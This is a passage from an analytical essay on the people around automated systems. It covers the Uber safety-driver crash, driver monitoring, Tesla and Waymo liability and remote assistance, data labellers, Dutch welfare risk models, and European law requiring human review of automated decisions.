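That leaves 173 feet, or about 2.7 seconds, to notice her and brake. The NTSB allowed only 1.9 seconds, apparently because it subtracted the full 2.1 seconds of braking from the time available. But a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. After also accounting for the view from the bend, the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds, but Vasquez had about one. She only needed to be looking at the road, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 faced a confusing situation.

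The Uber safety driver had been looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But streaming a show at the wheel broke Uber's rules, and the NTSB described the longest glance as deliberate, so the experiments on complacency explain only part of what she did.

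Uber had removed two other protections. Five months earlier it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. It had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, later recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The Volvo either stopped in time or hit the dummy at a much lower speed.

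### Do cameras keep drivers attentive?

The camera in Vasquez's car recorded her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a system that, when a driver looked away for several seconds, alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor.

An alert might have come too late for her last glance, which began six seconds before impact. An alert after three seconds would have left her three seconds to look up, recognise the danger and brake. But she had looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and a system that reported the earlier glances could have led a supervisor to intervene much earlier. A camera may therefore do more good by discouraging the habit than by interrupting a single glance.

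Many level 2 cars instead measured whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. The NTSB considered this a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. After the Florida crash, Tesla made its reminders come sooner and disabled automatic steering for drivers who needed three of them. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a crash in March 2019, when another Tesla drove under a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, and lost its roof. The driver had switched on Autopilot only about ten seconds earlier, too recently for a reminder to help.

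Camera systems detect a driver's inattention faster than those that monitor the steering wheel. In tests that the American Automobile Association published in 2022, they alerted drivers about 50 seconds sooner when the drivers were looking down with their hands off the wheel. A car going 65 miles an hour travels nine-tenths of a mile in that time.

Drivers also adapt to reminders. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on 14 people who were new to Autopilot and drove a Tesla for a month. Together they received 3,858 reminders in about 12,000 miles. They learned to respond quickly, but they also looked away or did other things more often just before and after a reminder. Autopilot based these reminders on whether it detected hands on the wheel, but drivers could learn the timing of reminders from a camera system in the same way.

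None of this shows that cameras prevent crashes. To find out, researchers would have to compare crash rates per mile in otherwise identical cars with and without camera alerts. Drivers can look at the road without noticing what is on it, just as the radiologists missed a gorilla on a scan. Experience with other reminders also gives some reason to doubt that the alerts work. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to strengthen its checks on drivers. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked, because cars with the new software had also crashed.

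### Who takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the system and its maker. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island accident and the crash of Air France 447. The idea combines two claims that need to be tested separately: that the person had little control over the failure, and that most of the blame fell on them anyway.

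Arizona prosecutors charged only Vasquez, having declined to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* records that they charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, and that she pleaded guilty to a lesser felony on 28 July 2023. That felony was endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

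The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

Whether Vasquez had little control is harder to decide. She could have prevented the crash by looking up and braking, but she had no say in Uber's decisions to use one driver instead of two, switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and program a one-second delay into the self-driving software. Her lawyer told the judge that with only one employee in the car, "It was not a question of if but when". The prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. That was her job, but research since Mackworth had shown that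 people are bad at keeping watch for long periods.

The two sides also disagreed about what she had been looking at. Her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was distracted by her own phone, which she had put in the centre console. She pleaded guilty, so there was no trial to settle the point. If her lawyers were right, part of the distraction came from her job, which would make her a much clearer example of Elish's idea.

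In a different case, a Miami jury divided the blame. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His Tesla went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

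McGee had more control than the operators Elish had in mind. Tesla pointed out that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The jury still held the company partly responsible, so the person nearest to an accident does not always take all the blame. The outcome differed from the one in Arizona partly because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages and make a company pay, whereas prosecutors choose whom to charge and then have to prove a crime. Uber also paid Herzberg's family, although no court found it at fault.

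Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no basis when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a driver can be mostly at fault without the company being blameless. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes $42.6 million in compensation, so the limit would be about $128 million.

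The objection from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, matters more for future drivers. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, the Chamber opposes making carmakers liable for leaving out safety features that are not standard in the industry. The NTSB had recommended one such feature, restricting automation to suitable roads, 19 months before the Key Largo crash. If the appeals court accepts the Chamber's argument, a carmaker could leave out this restriction with less risk of liability as long as its competitors did too, and drivers would bear more of the blame.

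### Cars that call for help

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. When one of its cars meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent. According to Waymo's 2024 description of the job, agents can see live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can replay what just happened. They might say which lanes are closed or suggest a route around an obstacle.

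Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. It stressed that agents do not drive the cars or monitor them continuously, and that a car can reject their advice. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo also told the Senate that agents typically respond within seconds and that the car usually resolves the query by itself. The one exception to staff not driving is a US-based emergency team that can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to get it out of a traffic lane, although Waymo said it had done this only in training.

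This arrangement avoids much of the vigilance problem, because agents respond to calls instead of waiting for a rare failure. But an agent has only seconds to understand a scene that a driver would have been watching all along. This is Bainbridge's problem of working storage, though it is less serious when the car has already stopped.

The figure of 43 cars per agent is a poor measure of agents' workload, which depends on how often cars request help. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 agents worked without a pause, they could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. The real rate must be well below that, since agents who were always busy could not respond within seconds, but nobody outside the company can work out how far below.

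In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, how often their cars needed help. All seven refused to say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators* also found that half of Waymo's remote assistance workforce was in the Philippines, though not necessarily half of those on duty at a given time. No other company used overseas agents. Waymo requires these workers to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla was unusual in letting its remote staff drive a car themselves, at up to 10 miles an hour.

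The senator's office was also concerned about signal delays. Waymo's median delay was about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. A car travelling at 35 miles an hour covers 5 feet in the extra tenth of a second. That could matter to someone steering remotely, but it matters much less to someone answering a question about a stationary car. The report acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. When it announced its findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called on NHTSA to investigate and promised a bill to regulate the location, qualifications and response times of remote staff.

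### When help fails

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 raises a more serious doubt. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended, so Texas law required traffic to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped and sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These are the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

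In his report, Markey asks whether the agent lacked an American licence or had received outdated information over a slow connection. The NTSB places the agent in Michigan, so working overseas was not the cause. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the car and the bus were both standing still. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, so the mistake is not peculiar to remote work. This case differed in that the car had already responded correctly before the agent, who was supposed to help, made it pass the bus.

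Waymo's safeguard, that a car can reject bad advice, works when the advice contradicts what the car's sensors clearly show, as with a route through a wall. But a car that asks a question because it cannot tell the answer has little basis for rejecting a wrong one. The computer would have to check a person, which reverses the problem Bainbridge described, where an operator had to check a computer that did the job better. A more cautious design could require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, or have the car wait until the bus moves.

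Waymo had also tried to fix the problem in software before the January incident. It issued a recall in December 2025, after Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026).

Requests can also arrive together. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic signals across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stopped and blocked traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed some responses and added to the congestion.

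A company that hires enough agents for an ordinary day will not have enough for an event that affects hundreds of cars at once. If 1,000 cars requested help at the same moment and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need about seven minutes to answer them all. A fleet of human drivers has no such queue, because most drivers can work out what to do at a dead signal without calling anyone. Waymo could hire more agents, but they would be idle most of the time. It could also program its cars to send fewer requests, which would shorten the queue but leave more decisions to the software in unusual conditions.

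Agents sometimes do more than give advice. After a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. A driver would have been there to help the student in person.

### The people who label the images

In *Heteromation and Its (Dis)contents*, Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi (2014) used the term "heteromation" for arrangements in which a machine depends on people to do small but necessary tasks, mostly out of sight and for little or no pay. They summed it up as the machine calling for help. That phrase describes remote assistance almost literally, but the concept as a whole fits data labelling better. Waymo's remote agents are vetted staff, and the company has not published their pay.

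Driving software learns to recognise objects from examples that people have labelled. A labeller draws a box around each car, cyclist and pedestrian in an image, or sorts the points of a laser scan into objects, often through a long series of frames. Engineers then adjust the software until its output matches the labels. If labellers miss a pedestrian, they in effect teach the software that the pedestrian is part of the background. In 2020 Brad Dwyer, of the software company Roboflow, found that a popular public dataset for self-driving cars lacked labels for hundreds of pedestrians. Web users also produce labels, unpaid, when they prove they are human by picking out pictures with traffic lights or crosswalks.

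Evidence on pay comes mostly from journalists and small studies. In 2018 the BBC visited a labelling centre in Nairobi, Kenya, whose workers marked up street scenes for about $9 a day. The employer, Samasource, argued that this was far more than most had earned before, and that much higher wages would distort the local economy. That year, Kotaro Hara and colleagues studied the records of 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and estimated that the median worker earned about $2 an hour. The hours included unpaid time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. The data covered many kinds of task besides labelling.

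Irregular payment can be as serious a problem as low pay. The American company Scale AI, which supplied labelled data to makers of self-driving cars, owned a freelance platform called Remotasks. In 2023 the *Washington Post* interviewed 36 Remotasks freelancers in the Philippines, and all but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. In March 2024 Remotasks abruptly closed to workers in Kenya, who had little protection because they were freelancers.

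Employees in rich countries are paid more. Labellers at Tesla's site in Buffalo, New York, started at about $19 an hour in 2023. Some who were trying to form a union said that the company tracked their keystrokes so closely that they avoided going to the toilet. Tesla denied that it was trying to discourage toilet breaks and said that it timed the work to improve its labelling software. The difference in pay suggests that low pay depends more on where and how companies hire than on the task itself. None of these figures comes from a representative survey, and most are several years old, so they do not show what a typical labeller for self-driving cars earns now.

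Software has also taken over part of the labelling. In June 2022 Tesla laid off about 200 people who had worked on data for Autopilot, many of them labellers, as carmakers were increasingly using software to draw the boxes and people to correct them. The remaining labellers have to find occasional mistakes in output that is mostly right, which is the kind of monitoring that people do badly. Pay by the task makes this worse. The carmaker or somebody crossing the road bears the consequences of a missed error, while the labeller earns more by approving boxes quickly than by checking them carefully, unless the platform finds the error and rejects the work.

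## Roles that data systems assign to people, 2014 to 2026

Safety drivers, remote agents and labellers take jobs that help self-driving cars work, but other people, such as cyclists whom the software has to recognise, play a part without having agreed to. In 2020 the media scholar Maya Indira Ganesh extended Bainbridge's argument to all of these people under the name "ironies of autonomy". She argued that companies present the car as independent, when it depends on many people and puts them in roles they can neither foresee nor control.

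Bainbridge's operator knows which machine to watch and where the controls are. Ganesh thought this picture no longer fits, because an autonomous car is at once a robot that perceives and decides, a car that somebody may suddenly have to drive, and a data infrastructure. The infrastructure consists of the linked sensors, databases, models, companies and workers through which the car operates.

One person can have several roles in a day. A woman might supervise her car's automation on the way to work, then train similar software without pay by picking out crosswalks on a website. When she walks to lunch, she is an object that another company's car classifies. If her own car hits someone on the way home, she may be held legally responsible.

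### Subject positions

Ganesh calls these roles subject positions. A subject position determines how others see a person, treat them and hold them responsible. Unlike a job, it doesn't require the person to accept it or even know about it. For example, a traveller whose name resembles one on a no-fly list is a suspect at the airport, whatever they have done.

The idea draws heavily on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who used the word "apparatus" for the institutions, laws, measurements and ways of speaking that together shape what people accept as knowledge. Ganesh counts the scale of driving automation as part of such an apparatus, along with California's mandatory reports on how often a human has to take over from a test car. A company can improve its figures by testing on empty highways, but people still read them as a measure of how autonomous its cars are.

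Ganesh took the idea that one thing can be "multiple" from the Dutch scholar Annemarie Mol, who had studied the treatment of diseased leg arteries in a hospital. In the consulting room, the disease was pain when walking, and under the microscope it was a thickened vessel wall. Similarly, an autonomous car is a robot in an advertisement and a data platform to its engineers. This matters after a crash, because a court that treats the vehicle as a car will look for a driver.

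The American philosopher Don Ihde wrote that tools such as glasses become part of how people perceive and act, and that measuring instruments change what people can know. Ganesh saw something similar on a Tesla test drive near Philadelphia in 2018. The driver, a doctor, kept switching Autopilot off by accident because she gripped the wheel whenever the car did something unexpected, and the system treated a firm grip as a decision to steer. Tesla's representative told her to rest her hands on the wheel and let it guide her, so she found herself learning to hold the wheel in a way that suited the car.

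### Why people cannot foresee their roles

Information that people give for one purpose is often used for another. Amnesty International, which obtained partial access to four of the models involved, reports that Danish authorities merge public databases on millions of residents to supply up to 60 models used to detect benefit fraud. Someone who registers a new address is unlikely to expect it to be used in a fraud inquiry. Milan (2024) argues in *Talking to Machines* that organisations keep finding new uses for a data infrastructure once they have built it, and that people then find it harder to opt out. Parents, for instance, can do little when a school starts collecting data on its pupils.

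The categories are also hard to anticipate. Documents published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, show that one Danish model gives heavy weight to a score for being an "atypical resident". People cannot tell from their own circumstances whether they are atypical, because that depends on how everyone else lives.

A person's category can change even when nothing about the person does. Suppose an office investigates the 100 applicants with the highest risk scores each month. One month, the office investigates the person ranked 90th. If 20 people with higher scores apply the next month, that person, with the same score, drops to 110th and is not investigated. Retraining the model could have the same effect.

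When a data system fails, it can be hard to find out who is responsible. One company may collect the images for a self-driving car, pay another to label them, and sell the resulting detector to a carmaker. If the car fails to recognise a pedestrian, the pedestrian has no way of knowing which company made the mistake.

Automating one step also creates pressure to automate the next. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, in *Automated Media*, calls this the cascading logic of automation, which runs from collecting data to processing them to making decisions. Suppose a benefits office receives 500,000 online applications a year. Checking them all, at ten minutes each, would take about 50 full-time employees. If software selects 2 percent for checking, one employee is enough. But that employee never sees the other 490,000, so the office may well buy more software to check what the first program misses.

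Cost creates the pressure in this example, but an office can resist it. It could have the employee check a random sample of a few hundred unselected applications, or ask applicants for less information. Goffey (2019), in *Automation Anxieties and Infrastructural Technologies*, also warns against assuming that automation works, since a large share of computing projects fail. Andrejevic fears a "social de-skilling", in which people hand over decisions about one another to machines and lose the shared understanding on which those decisions depend. This extends Bainbridge's point about operators to a whole society, where it is much harder to test.

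### The digital subject

In *The Digital Subject*, Olga Goriunova asks what exactly a data system acts on when it acts on a person. At a lecture by an advertising company, one of her doctoral students gradually realised that the speaker was describing Goriunova from the data behind a single dot on a map. The speaker said the dot was probably a woman who lived on a particular street in South London, ordered organic vegetables and a lot of books, took the London Overground and was not on Twitter.

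A company can build a profile of somebody from traces of what they did and guesses based on what similar people did. Goriunova calls such a profile a digital subject, which is "neither a human being nor its representation but a distance between the two". It can therefore affect a person without describing them accurately. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences service, for example, compared a company's customers with other Facebook users and showed the company's advertisements to users who resembled the customers. People could be put in that group without having visited the company's website, so asking the company to delete their data would not have removed them.

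An advertiser loses little by showing a sofa ad to the wrong person, but Goriunova points out that the law needs an identifiable person who can owe a debt or go to prison. A public authority therefore has a reason to treat a probable match as a fact about someone, and this is where the distance between person and profile can do the most harm. Her concept is broad, covering email inboxes, search histories and fake accounts as well as risk scores, so it is more useful for describing how a profile harmed someone than for predicting which profiles will cause harm.

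### Which pedestrians a detector misses

Ganesh's most concrete example of an unwanted role was the dark-skinned pedestrian whom a car's software fails to recognise. She relied on *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), in which Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern divided people in photographs of American streets into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups and ran eight detection models on the pictures.

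A detector draws a box around each person it finds. Researchers compare this box with one that a human drew:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box.

If the detector's box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the overlap is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. That counts as a correct detection under one common standard, which requires 0.5, but not under another, which requires 0.75.

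Wilson and her colleagues' conclusion depends almost entirely on this choice. They scored the models on average precision, which is higher when a model finds more people and raises fewer false alarms. Under the strict standard, the average score was 67.1 percent for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 percent for darker-skinned people. Under the looser standard, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4 percent. The models found both groups about equally well but fitted the boxes less exactly around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box could give a car the wrong position for a person, which is a different fault from failing to detect them.

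Even the difference in fit is uncertain. Only 100 darker-skinned people appeared large enough in the test images to classify, and Wilson and colleagues calculated that a model's score for this group could be off by as much as 17 points. All eight models showed the gap, but they were all tested on the same 100 people. However, the team also saw the pattern in a larger set of images.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, later tested eight detectors with the looser standard. Their pictures included 789 darker-skinned people from the same collection of street scenes. They reported the share of pedestrians that the detectors missed, on average:

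| Pedestrians | Missed |
|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned | 30.2% |
| Darker-skinned | 29.7% |
| Men at night | 33.2% |
| Women at night | 36.6% |
| Adults | 23.8% |
| Children | 43.9% |

On average, skin tone made no significant difference. Three of the detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often. The two studies' results are closer than their conclusions suggest, since neither found a meaningful gap under the looser standard. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) still presents it as established that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often.

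The difference between adults and children is much larger and appeared in all eight detectors. Children take up less of the picture, which probably explains part of the difference. Both studies tested detectors on single photographs, but many self-driving cars also use radar, laser scans and a sequence of images, so neither study shows how often a complete car fails to detect a person.

The results weaken Ganesh's example but not her broader point that errors can fall unevenly on people who don't know about the risk. The crash in Tempe is a better example, because Elaine Herzberg could not have known that Uber's software kept reclassifying her, or that this affected whether the car would brake.

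### Parents and officials in the Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authorities also administer childcare benefits. From 2013 they used a "risk classification model" that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores.

When the model selected a parent, the authorities suspended the benefit and investigated. They asked for more evidence but often refused to say what was missing or wrong. They could demand large sums back at once and treat the parent as a fraudster over a forgotten signature or a late payment of the parent's own contribution. They falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. Some families lost their homes, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

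According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), a civil servant had to review each flagged case by hand but received no information about why the score was high. The official could still examine the application, for instance to see whether the parent had signed the childcare contract, but could not judge whether the score made sense or notice that nationality had raised it. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk, and then finds that a signature is missing, may easily take this as proof that the computer was right.

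The parents needed to know why the authorities had selected them and what was wrong with their applications. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* attributes their lack of answers to the official's lack of information. That explains why nobody could tell them the reason for their selection, but an official who stopped a payment over a missing document could have named the document. The authorities chose not to tell parents what was wrong with their applications, and the model had little to do with that choice.

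The model also adjusted itself based on experience, which Amnesty International says created a discriminatory loop. Such a loop can arise even when both groups behave the same way. Suppose 10 percent of applications contain a small mistake, whatever the parent's nationality, and officials review 1 percent of applications from Dutch parents and 3 percent of those from non-Dutch parents. Out of 10,000 applications from each group, they will find 10 mistakes by Dutch parents and 30 by non-Dutch parents. If the model treats every unreviewed application as correct, it will calculate that non-Dutch parents make three times as many mistakes and will flag even more of them. A model that counted mistakes per review would find a rate of 10 percent in both groups. Amnesty relied on official investigations and parliamentary papers and had no access to the model, so it could not measure how strong the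 effect was.

Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only one cause of the scandal. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to pay for their anti-fraud work, which gave them a reason to pursue doubtful cases. They also treated people as suspected fraudsters without using the model, searching by hand for all applicants of a particular nationality after suspecting some of them of fraud. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted that a small shortfall could cost parents the whole benefit. The data system helped determine whom the authorities investigated, but how much the parents suffered depended on laws and policies.

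### A separate system called SyRI

Between 2014 and 2020, the Dutch government used SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined data from several agencies to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law in particular neighbourhoods. SyRI was a program under the Ministry of Social Affairs and was separate from the childcare model, but some accounts confuse the two. Milan, for example, writes that SyRI scored people who received child welfare support and flagged those with foreign surnames or dual citizenship.

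SyRI ended after civil rights groups sued. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so the court could not verify how it worked. The groups did not have to prove that SyRI had falsely accused anyone. The parents in the childcare scandal, by contrast, mostly had to fight their cases one at a time, against an authority that would not tell them what they had supposedly done wrong.

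### Ironies in public services

Ironies of the kind Bainbridge described also occur in public offices. In a 2024 article in *Government Information Quarterly*, Ida Lindgren of Linköping University applied Bainbridge's argument to public services. She had previously led a project on Swedish municipalities, which handle much of the country's welfare administration. Lindgren explains in *Från blankett till robot* ("From form to robot") that advocates promoted automation as a way for municipalities to cut administrative costs and so protect welfare services.

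Lindgren, Toll and colleagues (2023) reported in *Från blankett till robot* that automation was demanding, required many kinds of expertise, and was more complex than people expected. Somebody has to know the registers, the office's routines and the law before a program can handle a case. The municipality therefore needs its experienced caseworkers most when it is trying to manage with fewer of them. If it automates the simple cases, new caseworkers will start on the difficult ones, without the routine work their predecessors learned from. Bainbridge had the same worry about plants that relied on the skills of former manual operators.

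Automation can also create new work. The Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers* reports that denials of applications for assistance rose by 50 percent in one American state. Applicants went without help until someone corrected the mistakes. That work fell to the remaining state employees, many of whom burned out and left. A plant operator sees an alarm when a controller fails, but benefits staff often learn of an error from an applicant's complaint, and people who give up without complaining leave no sign that the system has failed.

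### What would count against the theory

Ganesh's evidence, gathered between 2016 and 2019, consists of 20 interviews with experts from Germany, India and the United States, two interviews with Tesla owners, the test drive, two workshops and regular conversations with a futurologist at a German carmaker. It is good evidence of how people who study and build these cars think about the humans around them. One transport researcher told her that when a car could not interpret a scene, the company could just bring in online workers from Pakistan or elsewhere. Waymo's use of remote agents in the Philippines suggests he understood the industry well.

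This evidence cannot show how often people end up in roles they did not foresee, or how much harm this does. The 20 experts were academics, policy specialists and people from industry. Ganesh relied mainly on published accounts for the experiences of labellers, safety drivers and crash victims. She also made at least one significant mistake, writing that Rafaela Vasquez had been found guilty of negligent homicide when prosecutors had only charged her.

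The theory is also hard to refute. Foucault's apparatus includes laws, institutions and technology, so a harsh benefits law fits the theory as well as a biased model does. Paper bureaucracies also put people in roles they could not foresee, for instance through secret police files and credit records. Ganesh needs to show that data systems make this worse.

A benefits office could test part of the claim by explaining its risk model to a random half of applicants, asking all of them to predict whether the model would flag them, and comparing their predictions with the results. If those who had read the explanation predicted well, their roles would be foreseeable. If they could also avoid a flag by correcting wrong data, they would have some control. The office could repeat the test with cases that officials select by hand. If applicants predicted those no better, the problem would be bureaucratic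 secrecy in general.

### Whether legal rights restore control

In a Swedish survey covering tax returns, citizenship applications and financial assistance, Sundberg, Wihlborg and Denk (2025) found low awareness that public bodies make automated decisions at all. People who assume that an official assessed their case have little reason to use any right they have to ask how a computer scored it.

A right of access lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and correct mistakes. It helps much less when the data are right and the problem is how the model compares one person with others. An explanation of the score would be more useful there, but European data protection law gives the strongest protection against decisions made without human involvement. In the Dutch case, an official reviewed the flags but could not see the reasons for them, so parents may have had a weaker claim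 to an explanation than if there had been no reviewer.

The European Union's highest court has since narrowed this gap. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, it ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely heavily on the score. In February 2025 it added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, which an office will find hard to provide if it cannot explain the score to its own staff.

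An appeal can reverse a decision, but it helps less if the decision has already done harm. The Dutch authorities stopped payments first and demanded repayment at once, so a parent could lose a home before winning an appeal. Bainbridge advised shutting a process down when something seemed wrong, then investigating without hurry. But stopping a benefit is dangerous for a family that depends on it, so the equivalent of a safe shutdown would be to keep paying until an official has found a specific fault and told the parent what it is. This would cost the state some money that it could not recover from real fraudsters.

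None of these rights helps a child a car fails to detect, because the harm comes before anyone can appeal. Protection has to come from people who can act before the car is on the road. A regulator could, for example, require companies to report how often their complete systems fail to detect children and adults, in daylight and at night.

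## Laws that require a human overseer, 2015 to 2026

Legislators worried about automated decisions have often required a person to take part in them. That person's job is much like the one Bainbridge described, and legislators have seldom checked whether people can do it.

In 2015 Meg Leta Jones, of Georgetown University, applied Bainbridge's argument to the law. Jones argued that legislators and judges treat people and machines as separable, adding a person when a machine seems to be the problem and a machine when a person seems to be. Because the two depend on each other, such a rule can leave people with less protection than before, which Jones called an irony of automation law.

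One of Jones's five case studies concerns American railways. In the 1890s, workers stepped between freight cars to couple them by hand, and the moving cars crushed many of them. Congress ordered the railways to install automatic couplers in 1893. In 1894, 1 in 428 railway employees died at work and 1 in 33 suffered an injury. Once the railways had complied, the death rate was a fifth higher, at 1 in 357, and the injury rate was almost three-quarters higher, at 1 in 19. Jones attributes this to Congress automating a dangerous task without considering how workers moved around the cars and relied on each other. Casualties fell by 75 percent between 1920 and 1940, after Congress had set standards for working practices and inspections and the railways had started safety programmes.

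These numbers are weak evidence against the couplers, since they cover every kind of railway accident, and 1894 was a depression year with relatively little traffic. Red-light cameras, another of Jones's cases, are a clearer example. Some drivers brake harder when they see a camera, and the car behind hits them. A 2005 study for the US Federal Highway Administration found about 15 percent more rear-end crashes at intersections with cameras, but about 25 percent fewer side-on crashes, which tend to be worse. The cameras still had a small net benefit, so this kind of irony can reduce the benefit of a law without cancelling it.

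Jones's alternative is the "policy knot", a term that Steven Jackson and colleagues at Cornell University had used for the way rules, the design of a technology and people's everyday use of it shape one another. Jones wanted legislators to deal with all three together and proposed seven principles for doing so. For instance, designers should provide ways to detect and correct errors, test for discrimination, and compare different ways of dividing the work between person and machine. Under this approach, Congress might have tried the couplers in a few rail yards and watched how crews worked with them before ordering every railway to buy them. The principles are harder to apply to a technology that almost no one has used yet.

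Jones also examined a 1995 European directive that gave people the right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In Jones's view, the directive had done little to protect them from bias or error by people or machines.

### The word "solely"

That right is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

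Suppose a lender's software recommends refusing 400 applications a day, and one employee signs all the refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If the signature counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer "solely" automated and Article 22 does not apply. The signature then leaves the applicants worse off, because they lose the right to ask for a proper review. The parents in the Dutch benefits case may have been in this position.

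European data protection authorities tried to close the loophole in guidance they finalised in 2018. They said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied much the same test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement hardly more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had.

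The EU's highest court went further in the Schufa case. A bank had refused someone a loan, and Schufa would not explain in detail how it had calculated the person's credit score. Schufa argued that banks made the decisions and it only supplied information. The court rejected this and counted the score itself as the decision, because banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, conclude that a decision can count as automated even when the employee who makes it has real power to decide otherwise, if in practice the score determines the outcome.

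This test is harder to evade because it depends on what reviewers do, regardless of their formal powers. But a reviewer who usually agrees with the software may be careful or careless. If the software is right in 98 cases out of 100, a careful reviewer will agree with it 98 times and a careless one 100 times. A court would have to examine the other two cases to tell the reviewers apart.

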